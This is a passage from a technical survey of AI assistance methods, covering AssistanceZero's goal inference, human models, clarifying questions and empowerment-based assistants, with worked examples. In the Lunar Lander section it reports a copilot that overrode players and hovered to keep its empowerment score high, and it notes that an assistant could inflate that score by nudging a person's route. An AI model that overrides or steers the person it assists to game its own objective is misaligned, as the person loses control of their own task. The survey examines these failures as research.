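The sum runs over all plans θ. The actions of the person and the assistant are aᴴ and aᴿ, and p̂(θ | h′) is the network's belief about the plan after those actions are added to the history. The simulation continues until it reaches a situation that the search hasn't visited before, where the value head estimates the remaining reward. The program then updates the averages along the path. In training, it runs 100 simulations for each decision and favours the actions that it tried most.

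Training runs 256 copies of the game in parallel for 64 steps, updates the network, and repeats this 500 times, for about 8.2 million steps. The researchers chose the plans, so they can train the network's belief on the right answers by ordinary supervised learning, which gives a much steadier signal than PPO's rewards. The belief head tended to fit the latest houses too closely, so they added a penalty for moving away from its earlier predictions. In a smaller test, the assistant built 25% of the house with the penalty and 18% without it. Without a memory it built nothing useful, which is expected because all the clues lie in the past.

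Prediction alone doesn't explain AssistanceZero's improvement over PPO. Training the best PPO assistant to also predict the plan reduced the share of the house it built from 7.2% to 2.8%. AssistanceZero's advantage doesn't depend on search after training either. It built 27.3% of the house with search switched off and 27.0% with it on.

### How much it helped

The researchers tested the assistants on unseen houses with two simulated builders. One imitates recorded players, and the other also plans ahead and builds at about the speed of a real person.

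| Simulated builder | Assistant | Builder's placements and removals | House completed | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 200 | 70.8% | – |
| Imitation | Best PPO variant | 191 | 74.1% | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27.0% |
| Imitation with planning | None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| Imitation with planning | Autocomplete-style | 240 | 89.8% | 2.3% |
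| Imitation with planning | Fine-tuned | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| Imitation with planning | AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

The autocomplete-style assistant represents tools such as GitHub Copilot. It learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated sessions with the plans removed, and it acts when its confidence in a prediction is high. The fine-tuned assistant started from the same network, then learned to imitate an expert human assistant, much as developers fine-tune chatbots on example answers.

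AssistanceZero cut the second builder's work by 27%, and the other two cut it by about 2%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from, while AssistanceZero had millions of steps of practice. The researchers tried 540 combinations of settings to get the most out of those nine sessions. They didn't compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply when a single step is often just a move to the left, or with an assistant that maximises empowerment.

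Sixteen people then each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They didn't know which assistant was which. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0, with margins of 0.3 to 0.5. They also needed significantly fewer placements and removals with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero showed several behaviours that nobody had programmed. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. It could also finish a roof while the person worked on another part of the house.

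The expert couldn't see the plan either, so the remaining gap between 3.1 and 4.0 reflects how well each used the same clues. The study also made inference easier in one respect, because the game showed each participant the plan as a transparent blueprint, so nobody had to decide what kind of house they wanted.

### Why 10⁴⁰⁰ goals were manageable

The assistant's belief head gives a probability for each of ten block types at each of 1,100 positions, rather than listing the possible plans. These 11,000 numbers are enough to estimate the reward for a step, because the reward is a sum over positions and its expected value depends only on the separate probabilities at each position.

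Separate probabilities for each position leave out how the blocks go together. Suppose the house is either all oak or all stone, with equal probability. The belief head can only output 50% oak at every position, as it would for a random mixture. But the network reads the history again after every action, so once the person has placed one oak block, it can use regularities learned from the training houses to predict oak everywhere. These regularities are also why the counting bound in the previous section was not much of an obstacle.

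The game also has plenty of work that requires little knowledge of the plan. Digging the foundation requires only a rough idea of where the house will stand, while adding the final decorations requires specific information.

Some goals can't be divided into separate parts like this. A program with half its lines in Python and half in Java is useless, even if each line was the best guess at the time. When the reward depends on how the parts fit together, the probabilities for the separate parts don't determine the expected reward, so the assistant has to consider whole goals.

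Existing theory gives little reason to expect goal inference to work at this scale. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game with many rounds, in which the person's goal can change from round to round and the assistant sees the reward after each one. The two players need policies that work well together, and with only 10 goals and 5 actions per player, there are already 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. Their algorithms avoid searching through all of these pairs and guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's reward, apart from a shortfall per round that shrinks towards zero. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists believe is false. But the algorithms' running time is polynomial in the number of goals, and with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, even one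 operation per goal would be infeasible. AssistanceZero works with that many goals, but it has no performance guarantee.

### The price of a human model

Unlike an empowerment-maximising assistant, AssistanceZero needs a collection of realistic goals to train on and a model of how people act when they have one of those goals. To develop the human model, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. The participants worked alone in half of the sessions and with an expert assistant in the other half. Laidlaw and colleagues then compared eight human models.

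| Human model | Trained on | Cross-entropy with people building alone | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward only | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | Reward only | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | Solo sessions | 2.11 | 30% |
| Imitation | Assisted sessions | 2.13 | 40% |
| Imitation | All sessions | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | Solo sessions | 2.18 | 66% |
| Imitation with planning | Assisted sessions | 2.25 | 74% |
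| Imitation with planning | All sessions | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% |

Cross-entropy measures how improbable a person's actual choices are under the model, on average, so lower is better. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score of 1.98 means the model typically gave the action the person took a probability of about 14%.

The two models that only maximise reward predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people do, and the assistants trained with them did worst. One of them, PPO with some added randomness, approximates the Boltzmann-rational person of the earlier sections. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated, and it fell far behind real builders. The models that combined imitation with planning predicted almost as well, built at about the same pace as people, and produced the best assistants overall.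 It is encouraging that 18 sessions were enough, but five people building small houses are a narrow sample.

An assistant with a bad model of the person it is helping can do harm. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) looks at people who are still learning which of several options they like. An assistant with the correct model of how they learn improved the results for all four imperfect learning strategies in the study. But an assistant that assumed they already knew what they liked and only made some random mistakes could leave them worse off than no assistant at all.

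The model also has to allow for the fact that people know they have an assistant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example with two Tetris shapes made of blocks. At one point in the building, shape A needs a block at the side next, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants A, but the robot starts out giving A a probability of only 25%. She places a block at the side. A robot that models her as working alone reasons that she would certainly do this if she wanted A and would do it half the time if she wanted B. Its probability for A rises to

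(2 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 40%

so it still expects B and finishes B. Placing a block on top would only have confirmed B. Whenever the robot begins with more than two-thirds of its belief on B, nothing she can do in the time available will stop it from building the wrong shape.

The solution is to model her as someone who expects the robot to interpret her actions. If she had wanted B, she could have placed a block on top, which nobody building A would do. She didn't, which is evidence for A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in the class of games they study, one round of this reasoning lets both players settle the goal in a single step. In the Minecraft game, by contrast, the planning part of the human model assumes that the assistant will do nothing, so any deliberate signalling in the model has to come from the recorded sessions in which people did have help.

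### Goals written in words

People could ask a language-model assistant for anything, so their possible goals can't be listed in advance like positions on a grid. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a way to infer goals from a set that may be infinite, by proposing a limited number of candidates based on what has been observed and then filtering them with Bayesian inference. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to conversations in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. Their assistant extracts possible goals from what the user writes, ranks them with the help of simulated users, and revises the list during the conversation.

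REVOIR, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, uses such a list to decide whether to ask a clarifying question. In its tests on ambiguous questions, a language model proposes five descriptions of what the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The assistant then predicts the likely answers to a clarifying question, estimates how well it could act after each, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the downside of asking.

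Suppose someone asks for a coffee with milk, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants oat milk and a 40% chance that she wants dairy. The right drink has a value of 1 and the wrong one 0. If the assistant pours oat milk without asking, the expected value is 0.6. If it asks first, and the trouble of answering subtracts 0.1, the expected value is 0.9. But if she can send back a wrong drink, and doing so also subtracts 0.1, the assistant should pour without asking, because the expected value is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.96. Asking which of eight mugs she prefers could yield 3 bits of information, compared with 0.97 for asking about the milk, but the answer has little value if she hardly cares about the mug. An assistant that chooses questions by the number of bits they yield therefore makes much the same mistake as one that gives people control over the dust.

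REVOIR was tested in a simulated household with more than 230 objects, where users had hidden preferences about their meals. It satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences when it had examples from other users, and about 50% without them. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR did with the examples. In the tests on ambiguous questions, assistants that chose what to ask by information gain came close to REVOIR's accuracy but asked more questions. However, REVOIR plans only one question ahead, and language models played its users.

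This last limitation may matter a lot. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language-model assistants by having one model play a user with a hidden task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar set-up in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, keeping the judges and everything else the same, and then had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained with a language model told to act like a user beat the untrained original only 51% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58% of the time.

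A larger model made the fine-tuned user more useful for training, but not the role-played one. On a benchmark built from real conversations, the advantage of training with the fine-tuned user was greatest in creative writing. Suh and colleagues found no significant difference in maths and coding, where there is usually a correct answer whoever is asking.

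## How can an assistant help by increasing a person's control?

An assistant that knows nothing about a person's goal can still estimate how much she is able to do from where she stands, and it can act so that she is able to do more. To put a number on this, researchers borrowed an idea from the study of communication. A telephone line takes in one signal and puts out another, perhaps garbled, and its channel capacity is the most information, in bits, that anyone could get through it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, treated the world as a line of this kind. A person's next n actions go in at one end, and what she perceives n steps later comes out at the other. They called the capacity of this line her empowerment in the current state s:

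E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

Here I is mutual information, and the maximum is over all the probability distributions she could use to choose her n actions.

They were looking for a general-purpose drive for animals and robots that would cover a bacterium's need for sugar, a chimpanzee's for status and a person's for money. They were partly inspired by the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players noticed the value of having many moves available. Mutual information is a better measure than a count of moves because it accounts for different moves that have the same result and for single moves that have several possible results.

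### A room with a door

Suppose a person stands in the middle of a room three squares by three. At each step she can stay put or move one square in any of four directions, and if she walks into a wall she doesn't move. The room has one door, in the middle of a wall, which opens onto a large hall. Because each action has only one possible outcome, her empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of squares she can reach.

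| Steps ahead | Squares in reach, door shut | Empowerment (bits) | Squares in reach, door open | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.17 | 10 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.17 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 9 | 3.17 | 25 | 4.64 |

An assistant that looks five steps ahead would open the door for her because that adds 1.47 bits to her empowerment, but one that looks only one step ahead has no reason to. Salge and colleagues describe a 10 by 10 maze in which five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits at the worst positions, where 11 squares are within reach, to 5.52 bits at the best, where 46 are.

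Now suppose she is unsteady on her feet. Each five-step plan takes her to the square she meant 80% of the time, and otherwise to one of the other squares in reach, all equally likely. With N squares in reach, the capacity becomes

log₂ N − H(0.2) − 0.2 × log₂(N − 1)

H(0.2), about 0.72 bits, is the uncertainty about whether the plan worked, and the last term is the uncertainty about where she ended up if it didn't. Her empowerment is now 1.85 bits with the door shut and 3.00 bits with it open. If she walked steadily, it would be 3.17 bits with the door shut, so an assistant would increase her empowerment slightly more by steadying her than by opening the door.

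In that example all her plans were equally unreliable. When some actions are less reliable than others, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum. Suppose that in the hallway she can step left, step right, or push off on a wheeled office chair that rolls left or right at random. The algorithm starts by giving the three actions equal probability, which yields 0.67 bits. For each action it then computes d, the divergence in bits between that action's outcome probabilities and the average across all actions. It multiplies the action's probability by 2ᵈ and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Stepping left or right has a d of 1 and the chair has a d of 0, so the new probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which yield 0.8 bits. The next round yields 0.89 bits, and the result approaches 1 bit as the chair's probability approaches zero. The chair therefore doesn't reduce her empowerment,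 even if she uses it often. Using it would reduce her effective empowerment, the version in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, because that depends on what she actually does.

As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress, the distribution that achieves the maximum is only a way of scoring the state and doesn't predict her behaviour. For example, an agent that maximises its own empowerment may prefer to stand where it could jump off a cliff, even if it never jumps.

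A person's empowerment can depend a good deal on whether she can look before she acts. Klyubin and colleagues assume that she picks her whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without looking. Suppose one of two doors is unlocked at random, she can see which only when she gets there, and all that counts is whether she ends up inside. Her empowerment is 0.32 bits if she has to commit to a door beforehand, and 1 bit if she can look first. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version that lets her look. Most earlier work doesn't, partly because looking makes the computation much harder. Salge and colleagues expected it to make little difference in most situations.

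### Raising somebody else's empowerment

In most of the early experiments, agents maximised their own empowerment. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed that a robot should choose actions that maximise a person's empowerment instead. This would partly replace Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. Nobody knows how to define "harm" for a robot, but a person's empowerment falls to zero if they die and is very low if they are stuck.

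In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way. The beam can't hurt the robot, which can shield her from it with its body. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets her pass, but only if she is close enough to get past it within the time horizon. Her empowerment is low when the robot stands right beside her, because it is in her way. When the robot is far off, its exact position doesn't affect her empowerment, so it has no reason to come back.

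To stop the robot from drifting away, Salge and Polani add a second quantity, the channel capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. This gives the robot an incentive to stay where she can affect it and to respond to her consistently. If it always moves left when she waves, she can learn to use it as a tool. But the response need not be the one she would have chosen, so a robot that always moved right when she waved would score just as well.

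Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, use a simpler measure. They count the states that another agent, the leader, can reach within n steps under its own policy, and train a helper to increase that number. Where counting is impractical, they use the entropy of the leader's future state. Mutual information under the leader's own policy is this entropy minus the conditional entropy of the future state given the leader's actions, so the two are equal when every action has a certain outcome.

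Leaving out the subtraction lets the helper learn by watching what happens, without knowing what the leader's actions are or having a simulator to try them in. But randomness now counts as choice. The unsteady walker can reach as many squares as the steady one, so a helper that counts squares has no reason to steady her. Franzmeyer and colleagues do exclude randomness that the helper itself introduces, by measuring the entropy with the helper's own actions held fixed. The robot that carries someone to a room by coin toss would therefore not score higher for using the coin.

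Franzmeyer and colleagues' helpers did well with simulated leaders. In a game where two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, a helper trained only to increase the leader's immediate choices was about as useful as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, helpers trained this way protected the leader better than helpers trained on its reward. The researchers suggest this is because the measure of choice gives feedback at every step, while the reward changes only when someone catches the leader.

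### Four doors

Du and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called Assistance via Empowerment (AvE). As far as they knew, they were the first to use the idea successfully to assist real people. They illustrate the method with a robot that operates four doors, A to D, for a person who wants to go through C. If the robot tries to infer her goal and mistakenly concludes that she wants B, it opens only B. A robot that increases her empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D as well would not increase her empowerment further, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

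If we count staying put as one outcome, she has 0 bits with every door shut, 1 bit with B open, and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits with B and C open. Opening all four doors still gives her 1.58 bits. The robot doesn't need to guess where she wants to go, but it must know how wide she is and where each door leads.

In AvE, the assistant learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward that has two parts:

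R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c × E_human(s_h)

s_a is the assistant's state and s_h is the person's. R_original covers anything besides the person's goal that the assistant should care about, such as not bumping into things. E_human is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and c ≥ 0 is the weight on this estimate.

Computing E_human requires the probable result of each sequence of actions she could take, but not the probability that she will take it. If she changes her mind and heads for the office instead of the kitchen, every number in the calculation stays the same. Her behaviour still affects what the assistant learns, because the assistant adds up its reward over the states the two of them pass through. If she never goes near the stairs, for example, the assistant gets little practice at clearing them.

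### What the designer has to supply instead

The assistant no longer needs a list of goals or a theory of how people pursue them, but it does need to know what the person can do and what would happen if she did it. If the robot at the four doors mistakenly thought that she could fit through A, it would open A and estimate her control at 2 bits. According to Salge and Polani, the robot must pick out the person, list her possible actions, model how she perceives the world, and predict the results. Any uncertainty about the results lowers the estimate just as real noise would. An assistant might therefore steer her away from a useful tool because it hadn't yet learned what the tool does.

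The designer also has to decide which features of the world to include in the state. Salge and colleagues describe simulations, originally by Klyubin and colleagues, with a box in the middle of an open floor. A box that won't move lowers the agent's empowerment nearby by getting in the way. When the agent can push the box and perceive where it is, the agent's empowerment is highest near the box, because two routes to the same square may leave the box in different places. When the agent can push the box but can't perceive it, empowerment is the same everywhere, as if there were no box. The agent has the same powers in these last two cases, and only the list of variables differs. Similarly, a lamp that a person could switch on or off wherever she ended up would add 1 bit to her empowerment if the state includes it, as much as doubling the number of squares in her reach. The designer has to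 decide whether an assistant should put equal effort into both.

Salge and Polani call the horizon the central free parameter. It can be too short, as in the room with the door, or too long. With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in the 100-square maze can get from any square to any other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, in every square, which gives it no basis for choosing between them.

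Franzmeyer and colleagues ran Du and colleagues' code in two small grid scenarios and found that AvE's behaviour depended heavily on how far ahead the helper looked. In the first scenario, a door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch, and the leader can't reach an apple unless the door is open. In the second, the apple lies in a dead end, and the leader can reach it unless the helper is in the way. Looking one step ahead, the AvE helper left the door shut but kept clear of the dead end. Looking three steps ahead, it opened the door but blocked the dead end. Looking twelve steps ahead, it left the door shut and blocked the dead end. Franzmeyer and colleagues' own method worked in both scenarios with a long horizon and enough weight on the future. With a short horizon, it too could block the dead end, where the leader would have had few choices apart from the apple. They suspect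 that AvE's estimate mixes in some of the helper's own options.

Finally, the designer has to decide whose control the assistant should consider, since *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that assisting one person by increasing their control can disempower a bystander.

Some of these requirements are easier to meet than specifying a reward. For example, a designer can test whether a person fits through a door. But the choice of variables and horizon is an untestable judgement about what is worth controlling, and it brings back some of the assumptions about what people want that the method was supposed to avoid.

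### Blocks in a grid

Du and colleagues compared AvE with goal inference in a simulated grid. A simulated person heads straight for a goal square, but she is trapped by blocks she can't move. Either two blocks trap her in a corner or four surround her in the centre, one on each side. The assistant sees the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it can push a block into any free adjacent square. Each condition had 100 trials with randomly placed goals, and a trial failed if she hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

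| Assistant | Success, corner | Mean steps, corner | Success, centre | Mean steps, centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it from all squares | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |

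With a short, correct list, goal inference was the better method. It never failed, and in the centre the person needed 2.57 steps, compared with 4.8 with empowerment. An assistant that maximises empowerment does not favour the block between her and her goal, so it often clears another side first. When the list was wrong or very long, goal inference failed in about half of the centre trials, while empowerment succeeded every time. Inference from all squares looks so fast because the averages leave out failed trials. If each failure counted as 1,000 steps, that method's average in the centre would be about 501.

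The goal-inferring assistant failed in much the same way each time. When it was wrong or unsure about the goal, it would push a block onto the goal square. The person then walked up to the block and waited. Since she had stopped moving, the assistant learned nothing more from her, and they stayed stuck until time ran out. An assistant that maximises empowerment would move the block, because a block beside her takes away one of the squares she could step into. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment at this point would have let the goal-inferring assistant recover, and they suggest combining the methods.

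Goal inference may not have to fail like this when the true goal is on the list. Somebody who walks up to a block and stands there is giving a fairly strong hint that she wants the square underneath, and an assistant with a better model of human behavior would pick it up. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers asked exactly how the baseline updated its beliefs. Laidlaw and colleagues' AssistanceZero later handled more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so the 50% probably reflects this particular baseline more than the size of the list. The 55% is better evidence for empowerment, because no method of updating can find a goal that isn't on the list.

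The grid is also a favourable test for the method because, as another reviewer noted, having more reachable states in these tests directly improves the chance of reaching the goal. More reachable states did not improve that chance in Franzmeyer and colleagues' dead end.

### A copilot for a lunar lander

Du and colleagues tested their method with real people on Lunar Lander, a game most people find very difficult, in which two flags mark the landing site. A copilot shared the controls and could replace the player's input when it rated that input worse than the best available one by more than a set margin. It received data on the lander's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not on where the flags were. Only one of the copilot's two versions received a bonus for empowerment. Computing true empowerment would have been too slow, so the bonus was a rough estimate, the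 variance of the lander's final position over ten random simulated flights.

They first tried the copilots with simulated pilots, made by spoiling a program that could land 58.2% of the time on its own.

| Pilot's flaw | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
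| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The bonus helped most with the pilot that often took the wrong action. Without it, that pilot did worse with a copilot than alone.

Twenty people then played 25 practice games and 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. The researchers balanced the order of the copilots because extra practice could affect the results. With the bonus, the share of successful landings rose from 17% to 33% (standard deviations of 9 and 7 points), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The copilot with the bonus slowed the lander down and kept it stable, although nobody had programmed it to, and this gave players time to steer. The other copilot sometimes took over and flew away from the flags.

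Players agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They also rated it higher for leaving them sufficient control (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of questions. This may be because, as several comments suggested, players felt that the copilot gave them stability but took away some of their control over the left and right thrusters.

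However, both copilots also received a reward for landing at the flags, so the study did not test help without goals. The copilots could see the player's last 20 inputs and could earn more of this reward by using them to infer where the flags were. Du and colleagues acknowledge that such training implicitly attempts to infer the goal. A third reviewer described the set-up as a combination of goal-agnostic and goal-oriented assistance, and asked why the reward included landing if that description was wrong. The study is therefore good evidence that an empowerment bonus can improve an assistant that is already rewarded for achieving the person's goal. The evidence that empowerment works without such a reward comes from the grid, where a program stood in for the person.

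Without the landing reward, or with too much weight on the bonus, the copilot may stop the player from landing. Du and colleagues found that when this weight, c, was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. It did so because a lander in mid-air can still go almost anywhere, while touching down ends the game.

Some made-up numbers show how the balance tips. Suppose hovering is worth 3 bits at every step, a landing earns 100 points and ends the game, and the discount factor is 0.99. Hovering for ever is then worth

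c × 3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300c

so the copilot should land if c is below one third and hover if it is above. Nothing about the person's empowerment says where in that range c ought to be. Du and colleagues settled on 0.001 after trying values from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots and counting successful landings, which they could do only because they knew that the pilots wanted to land.

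## How is a person's control estimated in large state spaces?

In the room with the door, a person has five possible actions at each step, and we can count the squares within her reach by hand. Over five steps, she has 5⁵, or 3,125, possible action sequences. Over ten steps she has about 9.8 million, and over twenty about 95 trillion. To compute her empowerment exactly, an assistant has to know how likely each sequence is to lead to each state, and repeat the calculation for every state she might be in.

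The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which found her best mix of actions in the hallway with the office chair, needs all of these probabilities. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, extended it to continuous states, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. Nobody can add up infinitely many outcomes, so they draw random samples of where each sequence leads and work out how probable each sample would have been under every other sequence. One round of the algorithm therefore takes a number of operations proportional to

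(number of sequences)² × (samples per sequence)

With 100 samples per sequence, one round takes about a billion operations for the person in the room looking five steps ahead, and about 10 quadrillion looking ten steps ahead. The algorithm repeats the round until the estimate settles, which gives the empowerment of one state. Jung and colleagues typically looked only three or five steps ahead.

Assuming that she chooses every sequence equally often would be much quicker than searching for the best mix, but Jung and colleagues show that it can greatly underestimate empowerment. If 99 of an agent's 100 actions have the same result and the other has a different one, the agent can choose between two results, so its empowerment is 1 bit. With equal probabilities, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits. Longer horizons can make the error worse. In another of their examples, an agent with two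 options has an empowerment of 1 bit however far ahead it looks, but many of its longer sequences end in a state that it can never leave. With equal probabilities, the estimate falls from 1 bit at one step to about 0.19 bits at five.

### Counting end states, or measuring their spread

When the outcome of every action is certain, an assistant can estimate a person's control by simulating a sample of action sequences and counting the different states they end in. Du and colleagues did this in their grid of blocks, with 1,000 simulated sequences for each estimate. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes a method that also saves computation, by keeping only the few sequences that contribute most to empowerment and joining them into longer ones. Both methods need a simulator, or at least a model of what each action does.

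A sample of 1,000 can't contain more than 1,000 different states, so the count never gives more than about 10 bits. Near that limit, it barely distinguishes between situations that offer very different numbers of options. 1,000 simulations will find about 995 different end states if 100,000 are equally likely, and about 999 if a million are, so the two counts are nearly the same even though the second person has ten times as many options.

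Counting also requires deciding when two states are the same. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) points out that a program counting text descriptions will treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states. In a continuous space, two end states almost always differ in some decimal place, so every sequence seems to have its own outcome and every situation gets the highest possible score. Jung and colleagues deal with this by adding a little random noise to the simulated outcomes. The designer must choose the amount of noise, which determines how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different.

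Du and colleagues acknowledge that the variance they used for Lunar Lander is only a proxy for empowerment. It assumes the noise is the same everywhere and small compared with the effects of the person's actions. On a simulated pendulum, the proxy was highest with the pendulum upright, as true empowerment is. In the grid of blocks, an assistant using the proxy got the person to her goal almost as reliably as one that used counting, but more slowly. It took 8.79 steps instead of 5.24 from the corner, and 6.71 instead of 4.8 from the centre.

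Variance can be higher in situations where a person has less control. If she can reach only the two ends of a corridor, at −10 and +10, the variance is 100 and she has 1 bit of control. If she can instead reach any of the eleven integer positions from −5 to +5, the variance is only 10, but she has 3.46 bits of control.

### Guessing the action from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid modelling the outcomes at all. Because mutual information is symmetric, they can ask how well the outcome reveals the action instead. They train a neural network, the decoder q, to look at the starting state s and the end state s′ and guess the sequence of actions a in between. However good or bad the decoder is,

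I(a; s′ | s) ≥ H(a | s) + E[ log q(a | s′, s) ]

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the mutual information, and the two are equal when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. The method needs examples of actions and their outcomes, but not the probabilities of those outcomes.

The person in the hallway tries to go left or right equally often and slips to the other side one time in ten, so her actions carry 0.53 bits of information about where she ends up. When she is in the kitchen, a perfect decoder gives "left" a probability of 90%, and the bound is also 0.53 bits. With a half-trained decoder that gives 60%, the bound is only 0.20 bits, even though her control is the same. An assistant that uses this estimate may therefore underrate a situation because its decoder isn't yet accurate there.

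A second network searches for the mix of sequences that maximizes the bound, and training alternates between the two networks. Mohamed and Rezende found that the resulting behaviour matched that of exact empowerment in problems small enough to check, and they also applied the method to images. But their agent sought its own empowerment, and Du and colleagues considered such methods too slow for an assistant that learns while a person is using it.

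### The control a person actually uses

Much of the difficulty comes from searching for a maximum, which requires predicting what would happen under policies the person has never followed. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* introduces Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), which drops the maximum and measures effective empowerment, the influence of the person's actions under her current policy. This can be estimated from recordings of what she does.

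ESR considers one action at a time. It asks how much the person's next action a reveals about a future state s⁺, which it picks by looking a random number of steps ahead. The probability of looking k steps ahead is (1 − γ)γᵏ, so with γ = 0.9 the average is nine steps, but much nearer and much more distant states also occur. The horizon no longer has a sharp end, though the designer still has to choose γ. The mutual information in a state s is

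I(a; s⁺ | s) = E[ log ( P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ) ]

and effective empowerment adds this up over the states that the person and the assistant pass through, with the usual discounting:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

Because of the sum, the assistant can gain by doing something now that gives her more influence later.

ESR's developers also offer a geometrical picture. Each of the person's actions leads to its own probability distribution over future states, and they claim that the mutual information equals the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between any of these distributions and their average. This is wrong in general. Suppose she goes to the kitchen 90% of the time and to the office 10% of the time, and always gets where she meant to go. The divergence for the kitchen is log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, and the divergence for the office is log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits. The mutual information is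 their average, weighted by how often she makes each choice:

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits

An average equals the largest of its terms only if all the terms with nonzero weight are equal. Here that happens when she chooses each room half the time, and both quantities are then 1 bit. *The Geometry of Empowerment*, which three of ESR's developers co-wrote, proves the correct version of the claim, which holds for potential empowerment when the person uses the mix of behaviours that achieves the maximum.

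The error doesn't affect the algorithm, which uses the average, but it does affect what we should expect the algorithm to do. In the picture, the assistant enlarges the range of futures open to the person, but effective empowerment can change when that range doesn't. An assistant could raise the score from 0.47 bits to 1 bit by making the way to the kitchen just awkward enough that she goes to the office half the time. Conversely, if she gave up on a locked stairwell years ago, unlocking it adds nothing to the score until she tries the door again. ESR's developers see the focus on current behaviour as an advantage, because the assistant supports what people actually do rather than everything they could do.

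Effective empowerment also counts some actions that have no influence. Suppose a person whistles just before going to the kitchen and never before going to the office. Whistling changes nothing, but it predicts where she will be, so it gets a positive score if the assistant treats it as one of her actions and the state doesn't record her plans. It scores zero for potential empowerment, which is calculated using actions chosen independently of her plans. Relying on these predictions also makes the two approaches to assistance less distinct. ESR never computes a reward function for the person, but its networks may have to learn a good deal about where she tends to go in order to predict her future from her actions.

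### Turning a matching exercise into a reward

To use effective empowerment, the assistant needs the ratio of two probabilities of a future state, one that takes the person's action into account and one that doesn't. If the state is an image, even one of these probabilities is very hard to estimate. ESR estimates the ratio with contrastive learning, a technique based on a matching task.

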